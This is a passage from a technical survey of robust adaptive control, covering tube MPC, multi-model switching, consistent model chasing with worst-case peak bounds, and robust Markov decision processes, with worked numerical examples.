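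Lorenzen and colleagues base the terminal set on the entire initial range of parameters, even after the data have excluded most of it. This provides some protection if the controller has to readmit excluded models. Suppose the initial range in the example runs from 1.2 to 2.4. With the rule u = −1.8x, the interval |x| ≤ 5.5 is then a valid terminal set for the whole range. While the state is in this interval, the controller can reopen any part of the initial range and still have a plan. If the state is outside, the old plan may have relied on the excluded models staying excluded. The protection is lost if an alarm forces the controller to leave the initial range of parameters.

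Gradual growth is easier to handle because the planner can prepare for it. For parameters that drift at a limited rate, Lorenzen and colleagues plan each successive step against a wider set. If a can change by 0.02 per step, a plan that starts with the interval from 1.5 to 2 uses 1.48 to 2.02 one step ahead and 1.3 to 2.2 ten steps ahead, as long as these values lie in the initial range. When the next measurement arrives, the updated set is no larger than the one the plan assumed, so the proof still holds.

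### From stable systems to unstable ones

The adaptive controller of Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues (2014) already combined a shrinking set of models with tightened constraints. It uses a finite impulse response model, which predicts the output as a weighted sum of recent inputs. This works only if the effect of each input dies away, so the system must be stable without control. In a system with a = 0.9, an input's effect takes 44 steps to fall below 1 per cent, so the model needs over forty unknown weights to describe what one number describes in the running example. Lorenzen and colleagues note that the method therefore needs a long planning horizon and a polytope in many dimensions.

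Three years later, in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Robust Constraint Satisfaction*, Lorenzen, Allgöwer and Cannon applied the approach to models with states, which can describe unstable systems. They minimised the worst-case cost over the tube by solving a linear program. In a test with two states, three unknown parameters and a horizon of nine steps, the optimisation took 1.5 seconds on average and 1.8 at most.

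The 2019 version separates safety from performance. The tube still covers every surviving model, but the planner calculates the cost using a single best estimate of the parameters. The controller corrects this estimate after each step in proportion to the prediction error. In the running example, the rule would be

â(t+1) = â(t) + μ x(t) [x(t+1) − â(t)x(t) − u(t)]

with μ below 1/36, because |x| can reach 6. If the estimate is 1.75, μ is 1/40 and the input of −8.75 takes the state from 5 to −0.25, the new estimate is about 1.72. A poor estimate can make the controller inefficient but cannot make it break the limits, since the tube does not depend on it.

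This separation also improves the stability guarantee. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that

Σ‖x(t)‖² ≤ c₀‖x(0)‖² + c₁‖θ̂(0) − θ*‖² + c₂ Σ‖w(t)‖²

for some positive constants, where θ̂(0) is the first estimate and θ* the true parameter. The right-hand side contains the disturbances that actually occurred. If they die out, the state goes to zero. With the worst-case cost of 2017, the guaranteed final distance from zero depended on the largest disturbance that could have occurred. The new result doesn't hold for drifting parameters, although the tube still keeps the system within its limits.

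In a very similar test, again with two states and three unknown parameters, the median solver time fell to 0.068 seconds, with a maximum of 0.095, on a processor of the same type and speed. That is about twenty times faster, but the cost function and other settings also changed, so the papers do not isolate the cause. Requiring the inputs to vary enough to identify the parameters raised the median to 0.10 seconds. The test confirms that the controller stays within its limits, but it does not measure how much the updates improved performance over a controller with a fixed set.

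The main restriction is that a single feedback gain K must stabilize the system for every parameter value in the initial range. The stability proof also needs a single quadratic function that certifies this for all of those values. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive compared with classical adaptive control, but they consider such an assumption generally unavoidable when the state limits must hold with certainty.

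### Changing the feedback gain as the estimate improves

In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) try to avoid the common gain by building the tube around the current best estimate and treating the difference between the true and estimated models as an additional disturbance. In the running example, with an estimate of 1.75, the combined disturbance is (a − 1.75)x + w. It can reach 2.5 if the state may be anywhere between −6 and 6, but only 2.25 from x = 5. Dey and Bhasin therefore work out which states the system could reach at each step, then calculate a separate disturbance bound for that step.

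The gain, the terminal set and the shape of the tube are all designed for the current estimate and recalculated as it changes. Such a change could undermine stability, so consecutive designs must be compatible. If P_t is the matrix that defines the quadratic terminal cost at time t, the condition is

P_{t−1} − (Â_t + B̂_t K_t)ᵀ P_t (Â_t + B̂_t K_t) − Q − K_{t−1}ᵀ R K_{t−1} ⪰ 0

where Q and R are the cost weights on states and inputs, and the symbol ⪰ 0 means that the matrix on the left is positive semidefinite. The condition links only two successive estimates, whereas the usual assumption covers all the models at once. If no suitable design exists, or the new planning problem has no solution, the controller returns to the previous estimate and adds it back to the surviving set if necessary. The old plan then provides a way to continue.

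Another assumption in the paper limits this freedom. The terminal set for the first estimate must contain the next state for every combined disturbance that the full ranges of states and inputs permit. Under any model in the initial set, the true next state is the estimated one plus such a disturbance, so the first gain keeps the state in the terminal set under all of these models. Since the external disturbance can push the state in every direction, the gain must also stabilize every model, which means a common stabilizing gain exists. The method still avoids having to find one quadratic function that certifies this gain for every model, and it can replace the gain when a better estimate becomes available.

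In a simulation with two states, disturbances of up to 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, the tubes were visibly smaller than those of a homothetic tube controller that does not learn. The state also approached zero faster, at a lower total cost. Dey and Bhasin show these improvements in graphs, without giving a percentage or computing times. They leave the burden of recalculating the tube and terminal set to future work. Because the other controller does not update its models, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the gain.

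The tube controllers described so far assume that sensors measure the whole state. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) extends the approach to systems whose sensors measure only some outputs. An observer, an algorithm that reconstructs the unmeasured states from inputs and outputs, estimates the parameters, the current state and the initial state. It also keeps a set of possible parameters and a set of possible initial states, and removes values that are inconsistent with new data.

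The planner now has to tighten the constraints because the true state may differ from the observer's estimate, and that estimate may depart from the predicted path. The method assumes that some permitted states remain after tightening for the worst initial estimation error. It also requires a stabilizing gain for each model estimate. When the uncertainty sets shrink and the model estimate stays the same, the old plan remains valid for the reason given above. A new model estimate changes the planner's prediction model, which the old plan may no longer fit. The controller then needs the same kind of fallback as in the full-state version.

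### Computing time in larger systems

The tests above had only two states, and polytopes require more computation as systems grow. A box in two dimensions has four corners, while a box in twelve dimensions has 4,096, and the planner has to check all of them at every step. In *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes*, Buerger and Cannon (2026) use an ellipsoid, which has no corners. They fix its shape in advance and let the planner choose only its path and size at each step.

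The method also covers nonlinear systems if the model is a known combination of smooth functions with unknown weights. The controller approximates the system by a linear one around a trial path, adds the approximation error to the tube and solves a convex problem for a better path. It can repeat this several times before it applies an input. If a new path makes the problem infeasible, the controller moves back towards the last path that worked. This guarantees the limits and recursive feasibility even if there is time for only one repetition. The designer needs a feedback rule that works near the target for all the models, which is easier to find than one that works everywhere.

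The table gives average times for one repetition on a laptop processor, for random test systems with quadratic terms and a horizon of ten steps. The last two columns come from 20 problems of each size.

| States | Inputs | Unknown parameters | Cone constraints | Seconds per repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 294 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1,274 | 0.434 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3,454 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 7,314 | 2.53 |
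| 12 | 4 | 12 | 21,994 | 11.08 |

Eleven seconds might be acceptable for a chemical process but would be far too slow for a robot. Boxes scale worse, because their computing time grows exponentially with the number of states. The ellipsoidal method took longer in total on small systems, since it needed more repetitions to converge, but it was much faster than the method with boxes when there were more than about three states and three unknown parameters. In those larger systems, the two methods lost similar amounts of performance to uncertainty. Simplexes, which have only one more corner than the number of dimensions, took about as long per repetition as ellipsoids but produced more cautious plans.

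These tests started with little uncertainty. Every parameter vector in the initial set was within 0.05 of the true one, and the disturbance inputs stayed within 0.01. The tests therefore do not show how cautious the controller would be just after an alarm had forced it to consider a wide class of models again. Redesigning the feedback rule and the ellipsoid's shape for a new set took about 0.05 seconds with two states and two parameters, but over 100 seconds with eight of each. A controller for a large system would probably have to keep using its old design until the new one was ready.

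### Branching over a finite list of models

Multi-stage MPC represents the possible futures as a tree, with one branch from the current state for each of a few selected models. The planner chooses different inputs for the states that the branches reach, but it must choose a single input at the root because the correct branch is not yet known.

In the running example, the tree might have branches for a = 1.5, 1.75 and 2. If the first input is −8.75 and there is no disturbance, these branches take the state from 5 to −1.25, 0 and 1.25, and the planner can prepare a different second input for each. This is more flexible than using a single gain, but the tree grows quickly. With three models and 20 steps, it would end in about 3.5 billion branches, so designers usually let it branch for only a few steps and keep the model constant along each branch after that.

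Keeping the model constant makes the plan somewhat optimistic, because the next measurement may not show which branch is correct. A reading of 1.25 fits both a = 2 without a disturbance and a = 1.9 with a disturbance of 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues handle small disturbances and errors in the estimated state separately. One controller plans over the tree with tightened limits, and a second keeps the real system close to that plan. The limits have to be tight enough to allow for any remaining deviation.

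The method updates the tree as measurements arrive, using the lowest and highest surviving values of each unknown parameter and their midpoint. Finding the lowest and highest values requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter, which can be done in parallel. Each problem grows with the number of measurements, so the updates stop after a preset time.

Abdelsalam and colleagues tested an adaptive controller on a simulated chemical reactor that had to stay between 60 and 90 °C. One constant in a reaction-rate formula was uncertain by 6 per cent in either direction. Because the constant appears in an exponent, this uncertainty changes the reaction rate at 75 °C by a factor of about three. The controller planned 20 steps of 30 seconds each, with three branches at the first step. It performed significantly better than the same controller with a fixed uncertainty range.

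The safety guarantee is weaker than for linear tubes. In a nonlinear system, the most dangerous parameter value may lie between those in the tree, although Abdelsalam and colleagues cite earlier work that found it more likely to be at the extremes. An update may also exclude the real parameter if the solver stops before it finds the true lowest or highest value, because the resulting range will be too narrow.

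The anaesthesia controller of Yousefi and colleagues, described in the first section, also starts with a finite list of ten patient models and discards those whose predictions are more than 17 per cent off. Discarding a model can only widen the range of permitted doses, for the same reason that a tube plan stays valid when the surviving set shrinks.

How much caution the controller removes depends more on which models it discards than on how many. If the model of the most sensitive patient sets the dose limit, discarding another model may not change the limit, but discarding that one raises it immediately. Wrongly discarding the most sensitive model is therefore the most dangerous mistake, because the controller then permits higher doses for the patient the limit was protecting. A stricter threshold than 17 per cent would remove more caution but make this mistake more likely.

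## Choosing among survivors when no single controller suits them all

The tube controllers of the previous section need one feedback gain that stabilizes every surviving model, and after an alarm there may be no such gain. Suppose the controller in the running example has to widen the range of possible values for a to −3 through 3. As the first section showed, the rule u = −kx works only for values of a that are less than 1 away from k. Those values span an interval of width 2, and the full range has width 6, so any choice of k leaves at least two thirds of the candidate models unstable.

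A controller can still keep the state bounded by changing its rule as it learns, as long as a stays constant. Ho points out that if a could take a new value from this range at every step, no controller would succeed. In the worst case, the term a x would always push in the same direction as the input, and the state would at least triple with each step.

### A bank of controllers

One remedy is to divide the range into parts small enough for a single gain. Four gains are enough in the example: −2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25. Each covers a quarter of the range and is within 0.75 of every value in that quarter. The controller uses one gain until the data rule out every value in its quarter, then switches to the gain for a quarter that still contains survivors.

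Suppose a is 3, a disturbance has pushed the state from 0 to 1, and the controller starts with the gain −2.25. It applies an input of 2.25, and if there is no further disturbance, the next state is 5.25. Only values of a of 2 or more are consistent with this, so one transition eliminates three of the quarters. The controller switches to the gain 2.25, and the state falls to 3.9, 3.0 and then 2.2.

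Rosa, Silvestre and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple-Model Adaptive Control With Set-Valued Observers*, extend this idea to systems with noisy sensors and states that are not measured directly. They give each region of the parameter range its own controller and set-valued observer. The observer calculates the set of states the system could be in, given the measurements, the permitted disturbances and sensor errors, and the assumption that the parameter lies in its region. If that set becomes empty, no parameter value in the region can explain the data, and they permanently rule out the region's controller.

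The region that contains the true parameter never fails this test, so with N regions there are fewer than N switches. The stability proof holds even if the controller never finds the right region. Suppose it settles on some region and the output then grows without limit. The region has survived, so one of its models could have produced all the measurements with permitted disturbances. But the region's controller stabilizes every model in the region, so the output could not have grown without limit. The controller may therefore stay in a wrong region indefinitely, as long as the system behaves like one of that region's models. Rosa and colleagues can guarantee the performance designed for the true region only by assuming that the inputs eventually make every wrong region fail the test, and they concede that this assumption is somewhat unnatural and hard to verify.

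The simulations used a mass on a spring of unknown stiffness. The stiffness was positive in one set of runs and negative in the other, where the spring pushed the mass away and the system was unstable without control. Each stiffness range had three regions, and the controller always started in the first.

| Possible stiffness (N/m) | Region with the true value | First region discarded | Second region discarded |
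|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 9.25 | 5 to 7 | 1 s | never |
| 0.25 to 9.25 | 7 to 9.25 | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| −42 to −0.25 | −13.5 to −1.65 | 0.5 s | never |
| −42 to −0.25 | −42 to −13.5 | 0.5 s | 1 s |

With positive stiffness, any of the three controllers would have stabilized the mass, so switching only improved performance. In the unstable runs, which are a harder test, the observers discarded the first region at the first opportunity. Larger movements make models easier to tell apart, which probably explains the difference. Rosa and colleagues did not compare the method with any other adaptive controller.

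The observers ran only every half second, while the controllers ran every millisecond. One update took up to about half a second on a 2 GHz desktop processor, because it involved solving 10 to 30 linear programs up to 20 times. The observers also had to enlarge their sets slightly, because a rounding error could otherwise discard the correct region.

A bank also grows quickly with the number of unknown parameters. With four regions per parameter, five parameters would require 1,024 controllers and as many observers.

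### Following one surviving model

Consistent model chasing, the method of Ho and colleagues from the first section, avoids the bank by designing a controller for whichever model it currently selects. At each step, a selector picks a surviving parameter value θ, and a robust design routine returns a policy for it. The running example shows why the selector should move its pick as little as the data require. Suppose the controller applies u = −θ(t)x(t), which would bring the state to zero if θ(t) were correct and there were no disturbance. The next pick, θ(t+1), must explain the resulting transition with some permitted disturbance w′. Substituting it into the system equation gives

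x(t+1) = [θ(t+1) − θ(t)] x(t) + w′, with |w′| ≤ 1

The true value of a does not appear. If the pick stays the same, the new state is within 1 of zero, however wrong the pick is. A wrong model can push the state further than that only when the data rule the model out and the selector has to replace it. A selector that switched between survivors unnecessarily would lose this protection.

Selecting a survivor is difficult because later data may exclude it. Mathematicians have studied this problem as nested convex body chasing, a game in which a player sees a sequence of convex sets, each inside the previous one, and must choose a point in each before seeing the next. The player tries to keep the total distance travelled short. The sets of surviving models fit this description when the parameters are constant, the original class is convex and the model is linear in its parameters.

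Ho and colleagues measure a selector by its competitive ratio γ. Between any two times, the pick may travel at most γ times the Hausdorff distance between the surviving sets at those times. For nested sets, the Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point in the old set to the nearest point in the new one. When the interval in the running example shrank from 1.5–2 to 1.5–1.9, the Hausdorff distance was 0.1 and the midpoint moved by 0.05. The midpoint of an interval always achieves γ = 1.

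In higher dimensions, several selectors are possible. Greedy projection keeps the old pick if it has survived and otherwise moves to the nearest survivor. The Steiner point is a kind of centre, found by averaging how far the set extends in every direction, and in one dimension it is the midpoint. For n parameters, Ho and colleagues give ratios of (n − 1)n^((n+1)/2) for greedy projection and n/2 for the Steiner point, which are 500 and 2.5 for five parameters.

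### The finite-mistake guarantee

A mistake is a time step at which the system violates its requirements, for example by leaving a target interval. Let M be the largest number of mistakes that the policies could make if every pick were within a distance ρ of the true parameter. Ho and colleagues prove that the combined algorithm makes at most

M (2γ diam(K)/ρ + 1)

mistakes over all time, where diam(K) is the diameter of the original parameter range. The bound has this form because the pick can travel only a limited total distance. While it stays within ρ of one surviving value, the design routine's own guarantee allows no more than M mistakes, and the pick can leave such neighbourhoods only a limited number of times.

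The algorithm never has to identify the true parameter. One version of the bound applies to any stretch of time and allows more mistakes the more the surviving set shrinks during it. But neither version determines when the mistakes will occur, so the last one may come years after the first.

When the surviving sets are not convex, the selector can move close to the nearest survivor at each step. The number of mistakes is still finite, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The policies must also be able to keep the system within its requirements once it satisfies them.

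### Pendulums and power grids

Ho and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, in 900 settings with different masses, lengths and amounts of friction. The cart had to stay within a limited stretch of track and below a maximum acceleration, the sensors were noisy, and the controller could not restart after a bad attempt. The controller used the Steiner point, approximated by solving randomized linear programs, and kept the same tuning throughout. The table compares it with the same design routine given the true parameters.

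| Time limit | Swing-ups completed, true parameters known | Swing-ups completed, parameters unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s | 40% | 20% |
| 12 s | 99% | 80% |
| 30 s | 100% | 95% |
| 50 s | 100% | 100% |

Ho and colleagues describe the online controller as only marginally slower than the informed one. That seems generous, since a fifth of the online controller's runs were unfinished at 12 seconds, against 1 per cent of the informed controller's. Still, every run eventually succeeded. The comparison isolates the effect of not knowing the parameters, but it does not show whether another adaptive method would have done better.

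An electricity grid is a larger application. Local grids change as operators reroute power or carry out maintenance, sometimes every hour, and the operator may not know which lines are currently connected. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*, use the approximate model

v(t+1) = v(t) + X u(t) + w(t)

where v contains the squared voltages at the connection points, called buses. The input u is the change in reactive power, which equipment such as solar inverters can adjust to raise or lower the voltage. The matrix X depends on the layout of the grid and on the properties of its lines. The algorithm keeps every X that is consistent with the measurements, and it can also learn the disturbance bound. Its controller plans one step ahead and keeps the predicted voltages a certain distance from the limits. This distance grows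 with the size of the adjustment, because a larger adjustment magnifies any error in X.

Yeh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a 56-bus grid from the electric utility Southern California Edison, using a day of real load and solar data at six-second intervals. Voltages had to stay within 5 per cent of 12 kV, and each controller could supply or absorb up to 0.24 megavars of reactive power. They report that the algorithm narrowed down the possible layouts quickly enough to keep the grid stable, both in the linear model and in a more realistic nonlinear one. Adding partial knowledge of the layout to the initial class improved performance.

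The theorem explains little of this success. Yeh and colleagues used greedy projection because the Steiner point would have taken too long to compute. With 1,540 unknown entries in a symmetric matrix for 55 buses, their formula gives a competitive ratio with more than 2,400 digits. The bound on the number of voltage violations is proportional to this ratio, so it is finite but too large to be useful for planning.

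The tests also appear to fall outside the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that some permitted setting can always bring the squared voltages at least 10.1 kV² inside both limits, which are 28.8 kV² apart. But a controller with perfect foresight would need 0.238 of the available 0.24 megavars just to stay within the limits. The simulations are evidence that the method can work in practice, but the guarantee applies to a grid with considerably more reactive power in reserve.

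### The smallest peak that any controller can guarantee

A finite number of mistakes could include a disastrous one, so Ho and colleagues also prove a bound on the size of the state. For the running example, with a between −3 and 3 and a start at rest, that general theorem guarantees only that |x| stays below about 638, while the actual worst case under the best controller is 4.

In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Ho proves that for any range from −D to D, a start at x = 0 and disturbances of at most 1, the smallest peak of |x| that a controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + D. The controller that achieves this bound computes the surviving interval at each step and applies u = −mx, where m is the interval's midpoint. This controller is a case of consistent model chasing, with the midpoint as the selector.

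No controller can do better, because it must choose its second input before it learns anything about a. Whatever the first input is, a disturbance of size 1 in the same direction moves the state at least 1 away from zero. This transition started from x = 0, where the term a x vanishes, so the controller learns nothing about a from it, and both a = D and a = −D are still possible. For one of these values, a x pushes in the same direction as the second input. With a disturbance of size 1 in that direction too, the next state is at least D + 1 from zero. Choosing inputs at random does not help, because the same argument applies to their averages.

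The proof that the midpoint rule never exceeds 1 + D depends on a trade-off between the size of the state and the remaining uncertainty. Let L(t) be the length of the surviving interval when the controller chooses u(t). The midpoint is at most L(t)/2 from the true value, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ L(t)|x(t)|/2 + 1

Ho calls the product L(t)|x(t)| the exposure. A transition leaves only the values of a inside a window of width 2/|x(t)|, and the further the next state is from zero, the further this window slides off the end of the surviving interval. A large state therefore leaves a short interval. Ho shows that, under the midpoint rule,

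L(t+1)|x(t+1)| ≤ L(t)

Since L(t) starts at 2D and never increases, the exposure never exceeds 2D. The first inequality then limits the state to 1 + D.

For D = 3, suppose a disturbance has moved the state from 0 to 1. The surviving interval is still −3 to 3, with midpoint 0, so the controller applies no input. The next state can be anywhere from −4 to 4. The table shows what follows if that state is zero or positive.

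| Next state | Surviving values of a | Largest possible deviation one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 only | 1 |

The state can reach 4 only if a is 3 and the disturbance is 1, so a spike to 4 identifies a exactly. The controller applies u = −12 and keeps the state within 1 of zero from then on. A smaller spike leaves some uncertainty about a, but never enough to allow a second spike above 4.

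The result comes from a recent preprint, but the proof is short enough for a reader to check by hand. Ho also tried to make the controller exceed 1 + D in numerical tests, using values of D from 0.25 to 500, and found no case where it did. The tests showed that when the state is very close to zero, rounding errors can put the window in the wrong place, so software should treat such a state as zero and leave the surviving interval unchanged.

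The result also implies that if D is above 5, no controller that starts at rest can guarantee to keep the state between −6 and 6, as the previous section required, however it learns. If the range of a is not centred on zero, D is half the width of that range. A system with a between 97 and 103 is highly unstable, but the best guaranteed peak is still 4, because the controller can cancel the known part of a.

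### The cost of choosing a different survivor

Once the first disturbance has moved the state to 1, the midpoint is the only optimal choice. Ho proves that applying an input of size d at that moment, instead of zero, raises the worst-case peak by at least d. (A non-zero input while the state is still at rest also raises it.) The bank of four gains is therefore suboptimal from the start. Its gains closest to zero are 0.75 and −0.75, so its peak can reach at least 4.75, and it can reach 6.25 if the bank starts with a gain of −2.25 or 2.25.

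Always choosing an endpoint of the surviving interval is much worse. With D = 3, suppose the state is 1 and the controller acts as if a were 3, applying u = −3. If a is near the other end of the range, the next state can be −5, which leaves values of a from −3 to −1. The controller must again choose an endpoint, and if the true value is the other endpoint, it is wrong by 2. Because the state is now −5, that error contributes 10 to the next deviation, and a disturbance of 1 can bring the total to 11. In general, always choosing an endpoint can produce a deviation of at least 4D − 1.

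A designer might arrive at an endpoint rule through optimism, the principle of acting on the model under which the best result is possible. In this game the best possible result is the same under every model, because a controller that knew a could always return the state to within 1 of zero, so the choice depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If it chooses the model that needs the least control effort, which is the one with a closest to zero, the peak can reach at least 5 when D = 3.

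Greedy projection has the same weakness. If it starts at 0 and the surviving interval becomes −3 to −1, it moves to −1, as the least-effort rule does, and the same sequence of disturbances takes the state to 5. It moves less than the midpoint does, but it stays at the edge of the surviving set, where its error can be as large as the interval's full width. Keeping total movement small is enough to guarantee a finite number of mistakes, but minimizing the state's peak also requires picking a model near the center of the surviving set.

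The selector also needs all the data. Ho considers an earlier controller, designed with John Doyle, that keeps only the transition from the largest past state. In one version, its peak can approach D² + D + 1, or 13 for D = 3. Part of the gap arises because that controller solves a harder problem, with no advance bound on a or on the disturbance.

### How far the exact result reaches

The value 1 + D assumes unlimited inputs. If a is 3 and the state has reached 4, the controller needs an input of at least 9 in magnitude to stop the state from growing under the worst disturbance. If inputs are limited to less than that, the spike that reveals a may also leave the state too large for the controller to bring back under control.

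The assumption that the system starts at rest also matters, because an alarm is likely to go off when the state is already far from zero. For a starting distance s of at least 1, Ho shows that the best guaranteed peak is the larger of s and 1 + Ds. If the state is 4 and no earlier data are valid, so the whole range from −3 to 3 is open, that peak is 13. The original example was milder because the falsifying step had already narrowed the range of a before the controller had to act.

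The peak is also a narrow measure of performance. Suppose that a is 1 and a single disturbance of 0.25 moves the state away from zero. With D = 3, the midpoint is 0, so the controller applies no input and the state stays at 0.25. Each transition from this state allows every a from −3 to 5, which includes the whole original range, so the controller never learns anything about a and never corrects the deviation. The peak doesn't increase as the deviation persists, but a sum of deviations over time would grow without limit.

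Nobody has found the exact value for systems with several states. Ho's preliminary analysis suggests that the worst case may include about one identifying spike per dimension, so the peak would grow roughly as Dⁿ for n states. The midpoint also has several natural generalizations, including the Steiner point and the centre of the smallest enclosing ball. These coincide on an interval but differ in higher dimensions, and the scalar proof doesn't show which one a controller should use.

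## Planning against an ambiguity set of transition probabilities

The models in the earlier sections put a hard limit on the disturbance, so a single transition could exclude one of them. Many models instead give a probability for each possible result of an action, and only a result with zero probability would exclude such a model outright. If a model gives an action a 90 per cent chance of success, three failures in a row have a probability of one in a thousand, which makes the model doubtful but still possible. The controller therefore needs a rule for how improbable the data may be under a model before it stops planning for that model.

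The usual framework for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in one of a finite number of states, and the controller chooses an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a random next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The controller looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. In this total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later rewards count less.

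In a robust MDP, the controller knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an ambiguity set. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the least favourable probabilities in that set. This applies the maximin rule to a sequence of decisions. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the approach to 1973 and its modern form to 2005, when two groups independently adapted a standard MDP algorithm to it.

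The simplest case has a single decision. A risky action succeeds with probability p, paying 10 on success and −20 on failure, and a safe action always pays 3. On average the risky action is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If the ambiguity set contains every p from 0.6 to 0.9, this value lies between −2 and 7, so maximin takes the safe action. It switches to the risky one only when the lower end of the interval exceeds 23/30, or about 0.767. A controller that used the midpoint, 0.75, would also take the safe action, because the risky one is worth 2.5 at that probability. The two methods disagree when 0.767 lies between the lower end of the interval and the midpoint.

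### Building the set from counts

Suppose the controller has tried the risky action 80 times and succeeded 60 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that after k successes in n independent trials,

|p − k/n| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 0.152. The interval runs from 0.60 to 0.90, as in the example.

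The choice of inequality affects the decision. Exact limits for a success rate, which take longer to compute, would give about 0.64 to 0.84 from the same 80 trials. If 85 per cent of trials succeeded, the Hoeffding interval would need 266 trials to bring its lower end above 0.767, while the exact limits would need a little over 100. Between those two counts, the controller stays on the safe action only because the Hoeffding interval is looser.

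When an action can lead to m different next states, a similar inequality limits the total error in the estimated probabilities p̂:

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ √( 2 ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / n )

With 80 trials, the limit is 0.30 for two next states and 0.50 for ten. The set must also cover every state and action at once. With 50 state-action pairs, a simple way to get 95 per cent confidence overall is to require 99.9 per cent for each. This widens the interval for the risky action from 0.15 to 0.22 on either side of the estimate.

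Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, states what such a set guarantees. Let z be the worst-case value that the planner computes for its chosen policy. Then

Pr(the policy's true value is at least z) ≥ Pr(the set contains the true probabilities)

If the set contains the true probabilities, the policy's value under them is at least its worst value over the set. If the controller repeated the 80 trials many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95 per cent of those intervals would contain p. This lower bound on the policy's value applies only to expected reward, so a single attempt at the risky action can still lose 20.

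The guarantee is often more reliable than the stated confidence, because it can fail only when the controller takes the risky action and p is below the interval. The safe action yields 3 whatever p is, and a p above the interval does no harm.

Statistical sets can gain values as data arrives, unlike the surviving sets in earlier sections, which could only shrink. If the next ten trials all succeed, the interval moves from 0.60–0.90 to 0.63–0.92, which adds the values between 0.90 and 0.92. A plan that stays valid only while the set shrinks may therefore no longer be valid after an update. A controller that recalculates the interval after every trial also has many chances to miss the true p, so it needs wider intervals that hold at all times simultaneously. The trials must also share the same p, so here too the controller has to discard counts from before a fault.

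### The robust Bellman equation

With several decisions in a row, an action's value includes the value of the state it leads to. Write v(s) for the best total that the controller can guarantee from state s, and P(s,a) for the set of possible distributions of the next state after action a. If the worst distribution for each state and action can be chosen separately, v satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

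v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

Here r is the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the minimum.

The worst-case expected value is often easy to find. Suppose three next states are worth 10, 4 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the absolute errors in those probabilities sum to at most 0.2. In the worst case, 0.1 of probability moves from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 6.2 to 5.2.

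Robust value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution:

1. Start with any values, such as zero for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the worst distribution in the set, given the current values.
3. Replace each state's value with that of its best action under these worst distributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values almost stop changing, then choose the best action in each state.

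Suppose the controller faces the risky-or-safe choice repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.9, and must spend one step on repairs, with no reward, after each failure. More trials have narrowed the interval for p to 0.78–0.9. The risky action is now worth at least 3.4 on a single occasion, more than the safe action's 3. The table shows the calculation for the worst case, p = 0.78.

| Pass | Safe action | Risky action | Value when ready | Value during repairs |
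|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.06 | 5.79 | 6.06 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 8.45 | 8.26 | 8.45 | 5.45 |
| 4 | 10.61 | 10.41 | 10.61 | 7.61 |
| Limit | 30.00 | 29.81 | 30.00 | 27.00 |

In the first pass, which leaves out the future, the risky action scores higher. From the second pass on, the time lost to repairs makes the safe action better. In this repeated version, the risky action is worthwhile only if the lower end of the interval exceeds 0.786, rather than 0.767.

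Grand-Clément proves that each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. Here the error starts at 30, so 55 passes are enough to bring it below 0.1. The controller can check this without knowing the limiting values, because values that change by at most 0.01 between passes are within 0.1 of their limits. The resulting policy's worst-case value is then at most 1.8 below the best possible. The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the same error of 0.1 allows a loss of almost 20.

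### What may vary independently

The equation above assumes rectangularity by state and action, meaning that the ambiguity set is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. A bad distribution for one pair therefore doesn't restrict which distributions are possible for the others. In this case, Grand-Clément proves that some optimal policy chooses its action from the current state alone, without randomising, even if each set is just a finite list of candidate distributions.

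Rectangularity by state alone is a weaker assumption. The transition probabilities in different states remain independent, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked. Suppose that exactly one of two roads is open on any day. The first is open with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Taking an open road pays 10 and taking a closed one pays nothing. A controller that always takes the same road can guarantee only 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it expects

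0.5 × 10p + 0.5 × 10(1 − p) = 5

for every p. No policy can guarantee more, because both roads are worth 5 when p is 0.5.

A set that is rectangular by state and action would discard the link and allow both roads to have only a 0.2 probability of being open, so the guarantee would be 2 however the controller mixed its choices. Ou and Bi explain the difference as a game against an imagined opponent called nature. Nature sees the action before setting the probabilities if the set is rectangular by state and action, but must set them before seeing the action if the set is rectangular by state alone. In that second case, a random choice can protect the controller.

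The robust Bellman equation still works when the set is rectangular by state, but the maximum now runs over probabilities of taking each action:

v(s) = max over π(s) of [ min over P in P(s) of Σ π(s,a) Σ P(s,a,s′) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

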